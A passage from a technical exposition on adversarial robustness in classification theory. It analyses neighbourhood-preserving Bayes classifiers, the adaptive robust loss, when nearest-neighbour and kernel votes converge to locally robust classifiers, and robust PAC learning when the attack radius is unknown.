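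At r = 1, no classifier can protect both of the first two clusters, because they are only 0.2 apart. The best option is to give up one, for example by predicting −1 everywhere below 4.1. The robust error is then 1/3, and the classifier misclassifies the whole first cluster even without an attack.

At r = 0.1, zero robust error is possible, but robust error does not measure protection beyond 0.1. A classifier that switches from +1 to −1 at 1.1 and back to +1 at 5.9 is optimal, yet an attacker can get an input at 6 misclassified by moving it slightly more than 0.1. Switching back at 4.1 instead would protect the whole third cluster up to a distance of 1.9, with no loss of accuracy.

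Chowdhury and Urner make the same argument with four equally likely points in the plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) are negative, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) are positive. A horizontal line at height 1 separates the classes, but it is only 0.1 from the negative point on the right, even though the nearest positive point is 1.1 away from that point. A boundary that rises to 1.45 on the right would protect both right-hand points at radii up to 0.55. Both classifiers have zero robust error at every radius below 0.1, so robust error at those radii gives no reason to prefer the second.

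The second boundary is not better for every point, because the straight line protects (1, 2) up to a distance of 1. Any accurate classifier must change its label somewhere between the two right-hand points, so their protected distances can add up to at most 1.1. The second boundary divides this total equally, protecting each point up to a distance of 0.55.

### The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier

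Clean accuracy determines labels only on the support of the data, the set of inputs x such that every ball around x has positive probability. In the empty space between clusters, a classifier can predict anything without changing its clean error. An attacker can move inputs into that space, so the labels there affect robustness.

The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier gives each point in the empty space the label of the nearest supported point. Let A₊ be the set of supported inputs with η(x) ≥ 1/2, and A₋ the set of those with η(x) < 1/2. The classifier predicts +1 at x if x is at least as close to A₊ as to A₋, and −1 otherwise. In the cluster example, it changes its label at 1.1 and 4.1, halfway across each gap. In the example with four points, its boundary is at height 1 on the left and 1.45 on the right. In the earlier example with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and η(x) = x,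 there are no gaps, and the classifier is the threshold at 1/2.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri then give each input x its own region V_x, over which the classifier should keep its label. For an input with η(x) > 1/2, the region is

V_x = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ < distance from x′ to the nearest supported input with η ≤ 1/2 }.

V_x therefore contains the points closer to x than to any input on the other side. The definition for η(x) < 1/2 is symmetric. If η(x) = 1/2, V_x contains only x, because both labels are equally good there and requiring robustness would be arbitrary.

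These regions need not be balls. In the cluster example, the region for the input at 6 contains every position above 4.1. The region for the input at 1.7, in the negative cluster, contains the positions between 1.35 and 3.85.

### Why these regions cost no accuracy

Astuteness over the regions V_x is the share of inputs x that a classifier labels correctly throughout V_x. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier's astuteness over these regions equals the Bayes classifier's accuracy. No classifier can have higher astuteness, since being correct throughout V_x includes being correct at x.

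The proof follows from the definitions. If x is a positive-side input and x′ is in V_x, then x′ is closer to x than to any negative-side input. Its nearest supported point is therefore on the positive side, so the classifier predicts +1 at x′. The same reasoning applies to negative-side inputs. So whenever the Bayes classifier is right about x, the neighbourhood-preserving version is right throughout V_x, and an attacker who must stay inside V_x cannot lower its accuracy.

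In the uniform example, astuteness over the regions is therefore 0.75, the same as the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. With a fixed radius of 0.1, the best possible astuteness is 0.64, because balls around points near the threshold cross it, whereas the regions shrink as they approach it.

The theorem needs one assumption that the paper does not state. Apart from a set of probability zero, each input must be some positive distance away from the other side. Continuity of η on the support guarantees this, but extreme mixtures violate it. Suppose half the probability falls on rational numbers between 0 and 1, all with positive labels, and the other half is spread evenly over the interval with negative labels. Every point in the interval then has inputs with both labels arbitrarily close to it. The tie rule makes the classifier predict +1 throughout the interval, so its clean error is 1/2,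 although the Bayes error is zero.

### Are the regions as large as possible?

The second theorem is meant to show that no classifier can be more robust without losing accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude that if a classifier f has astuteness equal to the Bayes accuracy over a collection of regions U_x, one for each input, then U_x cannot be strictly larger than V_x at every x.

The uniform example contradicts this. For x = 0.8, a position x′ belongs to V_x if it is closer to 0.8 than to 0.5, so the region stops at 0.65. But the classifier predicts +1 down to 0.5. Let U_x be everything above 0.5 for inputs above 0.5, and everything below 0.5 for inputs below it. For the input 0.5, which has probability zero, let U_x be the whole interval. The threshold's astuteness over these regions is still 0.75, and each is strictly larger than the corresponding V_x.

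The error is in the proof in the paper's appendix. The proof starts correctly, from the facts that f must agree with the Bayes classifier at almost every input and must keep its label throughout U_x. The next step is the claim that any region strictly larger than V_x must overlap the region of some input with the opposite label, so f could not be astute at both. This is true if each class consists of a single point, because the two regions then meet halfway, but it is false for the input at 0.8, whose region can extend down to 0.5 instead of 0.65 without meeting the region of any negative-side input.

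A weaker statement holds for all the regions on one side taken together. Suppose every U_x contains V_x and f is astute over the U_x with Bayes accuracy. Consider a position x′ closer to some positive-side input than to any input with η ≤ 1/2. Then x′ belongs to the region of that input and to the regions of all supported inputs close enough to it. These inputs have positive probability, so f must be astute at some of them and therefore predict +1 at x′. The same argument applies on the negative side. Hence f agrees with the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier except at ties and at positions whose nearest supported input has η = 1/2.

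Each region can therefore grow only as far as the classifier's boundary. Although the individual V_x are not maximal, together they almost completely determine where that boundary lies.

This result compares V_x only with collections that contain it. An accurate classifier can protect some inputs better by protecting others less, as the horizontal line does for the point (1, 2). Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri accept this and describe their classifier as a local maximum of robustness among classifiers with Bayes accuracy. Dividing the gap equally is a reasonable default, but someone who feared attacks on positive inputs more than on negative ones could choose a different boundary with the same clean error.

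### The adaptive robust loss

Chowdhury and Urner assume that η = 1/2 with probability zero and start from what they call the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. This classifier is the same as the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, apart from ties and other details at the edges of the two classes.

As described earlier, they measure robustness with balls. For a classifier h, let B_h(x) be the largest ball around x on which h keeps one label. The adaptive robust loss of h at a labelled input (x, y) is 1 if

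h(x) ≠ y, or B_h(x) does not contain the corresponding ball for the margin-canonical Bayes classifier,

and 0 otherwise. The margin-canonical classifier always satisfies the second requirement, so its adaptive robust loss equals its clean error. This is their counterpart of the accuracy theorem, and it is true by definition.

The table compares the two proposals in the uniform and cluster examples.

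| Example | Input x | Region V_x | Ball for the adaptive robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.55 | above 0.525 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Uniform | 0.8 | above 0.65 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Clusters | 0.5 | below 0.85 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Clusters | 1.7 | 1.35 to 3.85 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Clusters | 6 | above 4.1 | 4.1 to 7.9 |

Let D be the distance from x to the nearest supported input on the other side. The largest ball centered at x that fits inside V_x has radius D/2. The ball for the adaptive robust loss extends to the nearest part of the classifier's boundary, so its radius is between D/2 and D. The radius is close to D when data fill the space up to the boundary, and D/2 when there are no data between x and the nearest input on the other side. V_x can extend much further in other directions because it has no fixed radius.

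Stopping at D/2 makes the error over V_x less sensitive to small mistakes in the boundary. Suppose a learner in the uniform example puts the threshold at 0.51 instead of 0.5. Its clean error rises by only 0.0001, and its error over the regions V_x rises from 0.25 to 0.26. But its adaptive robust loss rises from 0.25 to 0.62, because the ball of every input above 0.51 extends down to 0.5 and contains positions with the wrong label. This loss stays above 0.6 however close the threshold is to 0.5, as long as it is slightly too high.

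No learner can place a threshold exactly from a finite sample, so the adaptive robust loss is too strict a target for learning. V_x can be just as strict when classes consist of isolated points, because it then also reaches the boundary. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore use slightly smaller regions to define convergence to their classifier.

### Estimating the regions from a sample

Both proposals depend on the unknown distribution. An ordinary loss depends only on the classifier, the input and its label, so averaging it over a test set estimates the expected loss. The adaptive robust loss also depends on the Bayes classifier, and Chowdhury and Urner concede that it is "not technically a valid loss function". Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri acknowledge that one cannot compute V_x in practice. They use it to judge a learner in theory, and methods such as nearest neighbours do not need the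 regions as input.

Chowdhury and Urner offer a substitute based on the sample. For each sample point xᵢ, let ρᵢ be the distance to the nearest sample point with a different label. The empirical version of the loss counts the points for which the classifier predicts a label other than yᵢ somewhere in the ball of radius cρᵢ around xᵢ. If c is at most 1/2, balls around points with different labels cannot overlap, because the two points are at least as far apart as either point's ρ. Without label noise, ρᵢ approaches D as the sample grows, and c = 1/2 then gives the largest ball inside V_x.

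When labels are noisy, this substitute makes the radius far too small. In the uniform example, a fifth of the inputs near 0.8 are negative. A sample of 1,000 points therefore has about 200 negative points per unit of length there, and the nearest one is on average 0.0025 away. With c = 1/2, the estimated radius for a positive point at 0.8 is about 0.001, while the largest ball inside V_x has radius 0.15. More data make the estimate worse, because the nearest negative point tends to be even closer.

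Chowdhury and Urner use the same distances in training, by adding random points from each ball to the training set with the label of the ball's centre. They proved that 1-nearest neighbour trained on this data still reaches a clean error near zero if c = 1/2 and the labels have no noise.

Chowdhury and Urner also tested this with small neural networks on five artificial datasets, whose inputs lay on curves in the plane, and six real ones. Networks trained on the original curves often put their boundary very close to the data, because no training points off the curves kept it away. For each training point, they added four random points from a ball around it, whose radius was either the same for every training point or 2ρᵢ/3. The results on a dataset of sine curves were as follows:

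| Training data | Clean error | Adaptive robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.104 | 0.288 |
| Best fixed radius (0.1) | 0.071 | 0.169 |
| Radius 2ρᵢ/3 | 0.038 | 0.140 |

The variable radius had or tied for the lowest clean error on ten of the eleven datasets. It had the lowest adaptive robust loss on six and was close to the best on most of the others. This supports the claim that a variable radius can remove the need to search for a good fixed one without harming accuracy.

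The evidence on robustness is weaker. Chowdhury and Urner estimated the adaptive robust loss by checking ten random positions in a ball of radius ρ/2 around each test input, and an attacker might find an error that all ten miss. Some test sets were also very small. On the immunotherapy data, every clean error is a multiple of 1/27, so the difference between 0.074 for the variable radius and 0.111 for the best fixed radius is probably a single test input.

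### When the attacker does not follow the data

A more basic objection, already seen in the uniform example, is that the attacker's abilities do not depend on where the classes lie. The problem remains even without label noise. In the cluster example, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier has perfect astuteness over the regions V_x, but its robust error at r = 1 is 0.6, because the attacker succeeds on nine tenths of the first two clusters. Giving up one cluster would reduce this error to 1/3. Local regions show how much robustness is available without losing accuracy, and this may be far less than the situation requires.

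The view of robustness behind the proposal comes closest to a reply. In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, the later version of their paper, Chowdhury and Urner (2022) argue that the process generating the data should determine whether a change of label is justified. If a small change to an input makes the other label more likely, a good classifier should change its prediction.

Whether this answers the objection depends on what the attacker changes. In the earlier example of students who pass or fail, a student who really studies 9 hours instead of 11 is more likely to fail than to pass, so the prediction should change. If someone only alters the record from 11 to 9, the student's chances stay the same, so changing the prediction is a mistake. Robust error suits this second case because it uses the label from before the attack. The argument for local regions is stronger in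 the first case, where the change is real.

If the classes are more than 2r apart, every V_x contains the ball of radius r around x, so astuteness over the local regions implies astuteness at r. The two standards conflict when the attacker can move a point further than half the distance between the classes.

### Where the classes touch

When there is no gap between the classes, the guaranteed robustness shrinks to zero as inputs approach the threshold. In the uniform example, V_x extends only halfway from x towards the threshold at 1/2, which is less than 0.05 for a fifth of all inputs. This limit follows from the requirement to lose no accuracy, since two inputs on opposite sides of the threshold can be arbitrarily close together.

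That requirement doesn't depend on how much accuracy is at stake, because the regions depend only on which label is more likely at each input, not on how much more likely it is. Suppose η is 0.51 above the threshold at 1/2 and 0.49 below it. The regions and the ideal classifier are the same as when η(x) = x. That classifier's clean error is 0.49, compared with 0.50 for a constant classifier. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.1, its robust error is 0.59, while the constant classifier's is still 0.50. Most people would give up one percentage point of clean accuracy to gain nine points of robust accuracy, but the local standard rules out that trade. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open whether another definition could balance accuracy and robustness better and still be achievable by an algorithm.

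## Which nonparametric methods converge to the locally robust classifier

The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier depends on the unknown data distribution, so a learner can only approach it as the sample grows. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri worked out conditions under which classifiers based on weighted votes converge to it. Nearest neighbour and some kernel classifiers do so without being given any attack radius, but they must average over more training points than clean accuracy requires. Histogram classifiers can fail to converge to it however large the sample is.

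### Neighbourhood consistency

The definition of convergence uses slightly smaller versions of V_x, the region of positions closer to x than to any input on the other side. For a number κ between 0 and 1 and an input with η(x) > 1/2, let

V_x^κ = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ < κ · distance from x′ to the nearest supported input with η ≤ 1/2 }.

The definition for η(x) < 1/2 is symmetric. In the uniform example, where inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and η(x) = x, the region for the input 0.8 with κ = 1/2 runs from 0.7 to 1.1, while the full V_x contains everything above 0.65. If the nearest input on the other side is at distance D, the largest ball around x inside V_x^κ has radius κD/(1 + κ), which approaches D/2 as κ approaches 1.

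A learner is neighbourhood consistent if, for every distribution and every κ between 0 and 1, its astuteness over the regions V_x^κ converges in probability to the accuracy of the Bayes classifier as the sample size grows.

The factor κ is necessary because V_x can reach the ideal boundary, which a learner may approach without ever matching. Suppose a tenth of inputs are at 0 with negative labels and the rest are at 1 with positive labels. The ideal boundary is at 1/2. Kernel voting with K(u) = exp(−u²) puts the boundary where 0.1 exp(−t²/h²) = 0.9 exp(−(1 − t)²/h²), which gives t = 1/2 − 1.1h². This boundary moves towards 1/2 as the bandwidth h shrinks, but always stays below it. An attacker confined to V_x can therefore always succeed against the inputs at 0, and the error stays at 0.1. With κ = 0.9, the region for 0 ends at 0.474, and the error falls to zero once h is below about 0.15.

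### Why k must grow faster than log n

Ordinary consistency requires k to grow without limit and k/n to go to zero. Here k must grow faster, because the vote must be right at every position in V_x^κ, not only at x. In the uniform example we can calculate how much faster.

On a line, the k nearest neighbours of any position are k consecutive training points. Consider such a run near a point p below 1/2, where each label is positive with probability p. The chance of a positive majority is roughly exp(−kD(p)), where

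D(p) = ½ log( 1 / (4p(1 − p)) ),

apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. D(p) is zero at p = 1/2 and increases as p moves away from it.

Now let k = C log n for some constant C. The chance of a wrong majority is then about n^(−C·D(p)). The number of separate runs in any fixed interval near p is proportional to n/k, so the expected number of wrong ones scales roughly as n^(1 − C·D(p)), apart from powers of log n. This number grows without limit if D(p) < 1/C, which holds whenever p is within ½√(1 − e^(−2/C)) of 1/2.

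| C | k when n is a million | Strip where attacks succeed | Share of inputs in the strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 80% |
| 10 | 138 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 43% |
| 100 | 1,382 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 14% |

For example, with n equal to a million and k = 27, a run near 0.3 has a positive majority with probability 0.014. About 50,000 training points lie between 0.30 and 0.35, and they form 1,850 separate runs. An attacker needs only one run with the wrong majority, and on average there should be at least 26.

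In a large sample, every input in the strip has a wrongly labelled position inside its region, no matter how small κ is. With C = 2, the error over V_x^κ is therefore at least about 0.8 in the limit, even though the clean error converges to the Bayes error of 0.25. The strip gets narrower as C increases but does not disappear.

If k grows faster than log n, the strip shrinks to nothing. There are at most n runs of k consecutive points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the deviation of averages, each run that lies below 1/2 − Δ has the wrong majority with probability at most exp(−2Δ²k). The chance that any of them does is at most about exp(log n − 2Δ²k), which goes to zero for every fixed Δ. If k/n also goes to zero, the runs become short, and the classifier is right everywhere except very close to 1/2. Nearly every input is then safe throughout its region, because V_x^κ always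 stops short of the threshold. For example, with n equal to a million and k = 10,000, the chance of any wrong majority among runs below 0.465 is less than 1 in 10,000.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that this threshold holds in general. Nearest neighbours are neighbourhood consistent if k/n goes to zero and k grows faster than log n, and the uniform example shows that no slower growth works for every distribution. But k = 1 is enough when labels have no noise and there is a gap between the classes.

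### The theorem for weighted votes

The general result covers any weighted vote, in which training point i has weight wᵢ(x) at position x. It uses two new quantities.

The probability radius r_p(x) is the radius of the smallest ball around x with probability at least p. When inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, r_0.1 is 0.05 at the middle of the interval and 0.1 at either end.

The splitting number T is the number of different groups of training points that can be formed by taking all the points within some distance of a position x that have at least some minimum weight. The position, distance and minimum weight can each take any value. Under kernel voting with a decreasing kernel, closer points have more weight, so each group consists of the training points inside some ball. Five points on a line have 32 subsets, but only 16 of them, counting the empty one, can be formed this way. For n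 training points in d dimensions, the number of groups is at most on the order of n^(d+2), which is far smaller than the 2ⁿ possible subsets when n is large.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that a weighted vote is neighbourhood consistent if there is a sequence of whole numbers tₙ for which four conditions hold:

1. The vote is consistent for clean error. This is unavoidable, because being right throughout V_x^κ includes being right at x.
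2. For every p between 0 and 1, the total weight on training points further than r_p(x) from x goes to zero, even at the position x where this total is greatest.
3. The largest weight that any training point has at any position, multiplied by tₙ, goes to zero.
4. log T divided by tₙ goes to zero.

Conditions 2 and 3 are stricter versions of the two main conditions in Stone's theorem, which apply only to a random input. Conditions 2, 3 and 4 hold on average over samples.

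Condition 2 uses the probability radius because an attacker can move inputs into empty space, where there may be no training points within a fixed distance. In the earlier cluster example, negative inputs lie between 1.2 and 2.2 and positive ones between 6 and 7. At position 4, the nearest negative input is 1.8 away and the nearest positive one is 2.0 away. Since r_0.05 is 1.95 there, the ball of that radius contains only negative inputs. Condition 2 gives these inputs almost all the weight, so the vote is negative, matching the nearer cluster.

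The number tₙ separates groups of points large enough to trust from those that are not. Take an input x on the positive side and a position x′ in V_x^κ. For nearly all such x, there are fixed values of p and Δ such that η is above 1/2 + Δ at every supported input within r_p(x′) of x′. Rank the training points in this ball by weight, from w₁ downwards, and let Yᵢ be the sum of the labels of the first i points. If the ball holds m training points, their total vote is

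(w₁ − w₂)Y₁ + (w₂ − w₃)Y₂ + … + w_m Y_m.

The coefficients are nonnegative, so the vote is positive if the sums Yᵢ are. A group of more than tₙ points has an average label below Δ with probability at most exp(−tₙΔ²/2). There are at most T such groups across all positions, and condition 4 makes it unlikely that any of them has an average that low. Groups of up to tₙ points may have mostly wrong labels, but condition 3 makes their combined weight negligible, as condition 2 does for points outside the ball.

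For nearest neighbours, the largest weight is 1/k and log T is at most about (d + 3) log n. The sequence tₙ must therefore grow faster than log n but more slowly than k. Such a sequence exists exactly when k grows faster than log n, for example tₙ = √(k log n).

This argument also explains why k need not be of order √(dn log n), the order used in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. Across all possible neighbourhoods of k points, the number of positive labels differs from its expected value by at most about √(dk log n). The vote is right if this difference is less than kΔ, so k need only be of order d log n/Δ². The earlier result allows for a deviation of √(dn log n), which is realistic only for neighbourhoods that contain a large share of the sample. With 10,000 training points in 10 dimensions, d log n is about 92, roughly a tenth of √(dn log n), ignoring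 constants and Δ. The same reasoning shows that the larger k is also unnecessary for balls of a fixed radius, a question Wang and colleagues had left open.

The proof assumes that η is continuous, and the result can fail otherwise. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and η(x) = 1/2 + |x − 1/2|, except that η(1/2) = 1. No input is on the negative side, so every V_x^κ is the whole line. But inputs very close to 1/2 have almost evenly mixed labels. If k = (log n)², some run of k inputs there will almost certainly have a negative majority, and an attacker can use it against every input.

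The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The values of p and Δ depend on the distribution and can be arbitrarily small, so the sample size needed for a given accuracy can be arbitrarily large. Rates require further assumptions, such as those Zhang and colleagues make about η when the radius is known. A later section covers these assumptions.

### Which kernels qualify

For kernel voting, the theorem gives four sufficient conditions on the kernel K and the bandwidth h. The table shows whether two kernels meet them.

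| Condition | exp(−u²) | 1/(1 + u²) |
|---|---|---|
| K decreases and has a finite integral over d-dimensional space | Yes | Only if d = 1 |
| h → 0 and nhᵈ → ∞ | Depends on h | Depends on h |
| K(cu)/K(u) → 0 as u grows, for every c > 1 | Yes: the ratio is exp(−(c² − 1)u²) | No: the ratio tends to 1/c² |
| (n/log n) · K(s/h) → ∞ for every distance s | If h√(log n) → ∞ | If nh²/log n → ∞ |

The third condition is the same as for convergence to the r-optimal classifier, and kernels with heavy tails fail here for the same reason. When a tenth of inputs are at 0 and the rest are at 1, the kernel 1/(1 + u²) puts the boundary at the point t where 0.1/t² is about 0.9/(1 − t)². The boundary therefore converges to 1/4 instead of 1/2, and inputs at 0 are unprotected in the limit if κ is above 1/3.

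The fourth condition is new and makes the bandwidth shrink very slowly. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−u²), a bandwidth of (log n)^(−1/4) is enough, but that is still 0.52 with a million training points and 0.44 with a trillion. For clean error with one-dimensional data, h = n^(−1/3) is enough, which is 0.01 with a million points. Much of the difference may come from the proof, which bounds the total weight from below as if every training point were as far away as possible. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri don't show that such wide bandwidths are necessary.

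### Why histograms fail

A histogram cannot learn a label for a cell that never receives data, so the earlier example in which it is not r-consistent is also a counterexample here. Half the inputs are positive and spread evenly from 0 to 0.25, and an empty cell from 0.25 to 0.5 separates them from the negative inputs. The histogram labels this cell −1, but the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier predicts +1 up to 0.375.

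The region V_x^κ of a positive input x extends up to (x + κ/2)/(1 + κ). For a fraction κ of the positive inputs, those with x above 0.25(1 − κ), the region extends into the empty cell. The histogram's error over these regions therefore converges to κ/2, or 0.25 for κ = 1/2, although its clean error goes to zero. Giving each position in an empty cell the label of the nearest occupied cell would fix this example.

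### A small test on two circles

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernels on data from two circles in the plane. Positive inputs, 70% of the total, were spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Negative inputs were spread around a smaller circle inside it, with radius 0.2 and its centre halfway between the large circle's centre and right edge. The distance from the large circle to the small one ranges from 0.3 on the right to 1.3 on the left, so different inputs need different amounts of protection. A fifth of the labels were wrong, so no classifier can have an accuracy above 0.8.

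One classifier used the exponential kernel exp(−u) with h = 1/(10√(log n)), which meets all four conditions. The other used 1/(1 + u²) with h = 1/(10n^(1/3)). For κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, a grid search checked the labels throughout V_x^κ around each test input. As the sample grew, the exponential kernel's astuteness approached 0.8 for all three values, more slowly for larger κ. The polynomial kernel's accuracy also seemed to converge, but its astuteness did not and was lowest for the largest κ.

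Each result is an average over three trials of 20 test inputs, so an astuteness of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to detect a large failure, but not to distinguish convergence to 0.8 from convergence to 0.75. The regions for smaller κ lie inside those for larger κ, so astuteness on the same test inputs cannot rise as κ increases, and the ordering by κ is therefore not evidence either.

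The comparison changes the bandwidth as well as the kernel. With 10,000 training points, only about 10 fall within one bandwidth of a typical point on the large circle for the polynomial kernel, compared with about 73 for the exponential kernel, so the polynomial kernel's votes are much noisier.

The bandwidth is probably the main cause of the failure, because the polynomial kernel's heavy tail should do little harm on these circles as the sample grows. Away from the circles, each training point's weight becomes proportional to 1/s² as h shrinks, where s is its distance. Averaging 1/s² over each circle gives a limiting boundary that crosses the horizontal line through both centres at 0.87 and −0.17, compared with 0.85 and −0.35 for the ideal classifier. The same calculation gives the right label throughout every V_x^κ for κ up to about 0.57. With enough data, the polynomial kernel's astuteness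 should therefore also reach 0.8 at all three tested values. The experiment supports the positive result for the exponential kernel but is weak evidence that the third condition matters.

### Adding balls to the training data

Chowdhury and Urner change the training data instead of the classifier. They train on random points drawn from a ball around each training point. In their theorem on 1-nearest neighbour, the radius of each ball is half the distance from its centre to the nearest training point with a different label.

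Without label noise, the clean error still goes to zero. The proof treats every point in the balls as training data. Let r be small enough that at most a share ε of inputs lie within r of the Bayes classifier's boundary, and divide the space into cells of diameter r/3. In a large sample, few inputs fall into cells without a training point. For the other inputs, suppose x shares its cell with a correctly labelled training point a, but the ball nearest to x belongs to a point b with the other label.

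- Since x is within r/3 of a, it must also be within r/3 of b's ball.
- The distance from a to b is therefore at most 2r/3 plus the radius of b's ball.
- That radius is at most half the distance from a to b, so it is at most 2r/3.
- Hence x is within r of b, and so within r of the boundary, which is true of at most a share ε of inputs.

Chowdhury and Urner state that the proof also works for random points from the balls. This needs a further argument, because a random point can be much further from x than the centre of its ball is.

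Unlike the theorem on weighted votes, this one gives an explicit sample size. With 3ᵈ d^(d/2)/(e ε δ rᵈ) training points, the clean error is at most 2ε with probability 1 − δ. The paper states ε, but the proof adds two terms of that size. For ε = δ = 0.05 and r = 0.025, the formula gives about 4 million training points in two dimensions and about 10²⁸ in ten.

The theorem shows that the augmentation does not harm the clean error of 1-nearest neighbour, but it does not show that the classifier becomes more robust. Without label noise, the augmentation is hardly necessary for 1-nearest neighbour, which, unlike the neural networks in the paper's experiments, already gives each empty position the label of the nearest training point.

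## Learning when the true radius is one of many candidates

Nearest-neighbour methods don't require knowing the attack radius, but their target, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, can have a much higher robust error at the true radius than the best classifier for that radius. Lechner and colleagues still aimed for low robust error at the true radius. If some classifier has zero robust error at that radius, the learner may not need to identify the true radius among the candidates.

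### Candidate attacks and their order

In this model, an attack u assigns to each input x the set of points to which the attacker may move it, including x itself. The learner knows a family of attacks that contains the true one, but not which one it is. It also has a class H of classifiers, such as linear classifiers. From a sample, it must produce a classifier that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has robust error under the true attack at most ε above the lowest in H. This must hold for every data distribution, whichever attack in the family is the true one.

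The benchmark is the best classifier in H, so the difficulty of learning depends on how rich H is. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which predict −1 below some point t and +1 from t up, have d = 1, because no threshold can label a point +1 and a point to its right −1. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3. Without an attacker, a class is learnable exactly when d is finite, and the number of training inputs needed grows in proportion to d.

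Lechner and colleagues call one attack smaller than another, with respect to H, if, for every classifier in H, the larger attack can change the label at any input where the smaller one can. A family of attacks is totally ordered if any two of its members can be compared this way. Balls of different radii under the same norm are totally ordered, because the larger ball contains the smaller. The radius may also vary from input to input, as long as, for any two attacks in the family, one has a radius at least as large as the other's at every input. Balls under different norms may not be ordered. In the plane, a Euclidean ball of radius 1 and a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.8 each contain points that the other does not.

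### Training for the largest radius that works

In the realizable case, the learner can find the largest candidate radius at which some classifier in H makes no robust errors on the sample, and use that classifier. At the true radius, some classifier in H has zero robust error on the whole distribution, so it also makes no robust errors on the sample. The chosen radius is therefore at least as large as the true one, and a classifier that is robust at the chosen radius is also robust at the true one.

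Suppose half the inputs are at −3 with negative labels and half are at 3 with positive labels. Any threshold between −2 and 2 has zero robust error at r = 1, but at r = 2 the threshold must lie between −1 and 1. This range shrinks to 0 as r approaches 3, so the threshold 0 has zero robust error at every radius below 3, which covers every realizable case. A learner who assumed r = 1 and chose the threshold 1.5 would misclassify half of all inputs under attack if r were 2.

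With more varied data, the sample determines the threshold only approximately. Suppose the negative inputs run from −5 to −3 and the positive ones from 3 to 5, and the closest training points are at −3.1 and 3.3. The rule then puts the threshold at 0.1. If the true radius is 2.95, the attacker succeeds only on inputs between 3 and 3.05, which make up 1.25% of the total.

For flat boundaries and Euclidean distance, this rule is the standard hard-margin support vector machine, which selects the boundary farthest from the nearest training points.

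### Why a single classifier may not be enough

Zero robust error on the sample does not guarantee a low robust error on new inputs. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that for some classes with d = 1, no learner that must return a member of the class can succeed, even if it is given the attack.

A simple example of the problem has a large number of positive inputs, far apart from each other. Each classifier in H has its own point next to every input, within the attacker's reach. It predicts −1 at its points beside half of the inputs and +1 everywhere else, and H contains one classifier for each way of choosing that half. The VC dimension is 1, because at most one classifier predicts −1 at any given point. If the inputs that occur are exactly those where one of these classifiers is robust, a small sample leaves many classifiers that are robust at every training input, and a typical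 one fails under attack on about half of the other inputs that occur.

A majority vote of any three classifiers in H is robust at every input, because at most one of them is wrong at any position. The vote is not in H. Lechner and colleagues also use a vote, which they build by boosting, a method that trains classifiers one after another, focusing on the mistakes of the earlier ones. They apply the largest-radius rule to a small subsample in each round. The final vote can be reconstructed from a small part of the sample, so it cannot have overfitted badly. They prove that this method needs on the order of d·2ᵈ·log(1/δ)/ε training inputs.

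Two papers remove the factor 2ᵈ when the attack is known. They use bagging, which trains classifiers on random parts of the sample and takes their majority vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, draws each part with replacement. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, form each part by keeping each training input with probability 1/2. With either method, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε training inputs are enough, the same order as without an attacker.

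Hanneke and Shaeiri's main argument takes four steps:

1. Leave out each of the m sample points in turn and train the vote on the others. Let q be the number of left-out points where the vote is not robust, and for each of them fix one position where the vote is wrong.
2. Half of all subsamples omit a given one of these points, and at least half of the classifiers trained on them are wrong at its position. The average classifier is therefore wrong at no fewer than q/4 of the positions, and at least one in 16 is wrong at q/5 or more.
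3. If q is above d, classifiers in H can produce at most (eq/d)ᵈ different patterns of errors at the q positions. So some pattern with at least q/5 errors comes from a share of at least 1/(16(eq/d)ᵈ) of the subsamples.
4. No classifier is wrong at a position that an attacker can reach from one of its own training points. All the subsamples that produce this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more points, which is true of a share of at most 2^(−q/5).

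These two shares are incompatible if q is greater than 60d. The vote therefore fails on at most 60d of the m left-out points, and its expected robust error on a new input is at most 60d/m.

Only the last step uses the attack, and it doesn't require the learner to know r. The largest-radius rule makes each classifier robust to at least the true radius around its own training points. Bagging with this rule therefore also needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε training inputs for any totally ordered family. For d = 10, this bound is about 1,000 times smaller than the earlier one, ignoring constants.

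### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case, the largest radius without errors may be smaller than the true one. Lechner and colleagues show the consequences with an example with three positions, which we can place at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. A quarter of the inputs are at 0 with positive labels, three quarters are at 3 with negative labels, and none are at 1. The attacker can use only these positions. H contains two classifiers. Both are right at 0 and 3, and they differ only at 1.

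| Label at position 1 | Robust error at r = 1 | Robust error at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At r = 1, the attacker can reach position 1 only from 0. At r = 2, the attacker can also reach it from 3. The largest-radius rule selects the first classifier, which has zero error at r = 1 but three times the lowest possible error at r = 2. The second classifier has error 0.25 at r = 1. No classifier outside H avoids this conflict, and the sample looks the same in both cases.

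A single query to an attack oracle, about the first classifier and the input 3, resolves it. For a general totally ordered family, Lechner and colleagues use binary search:

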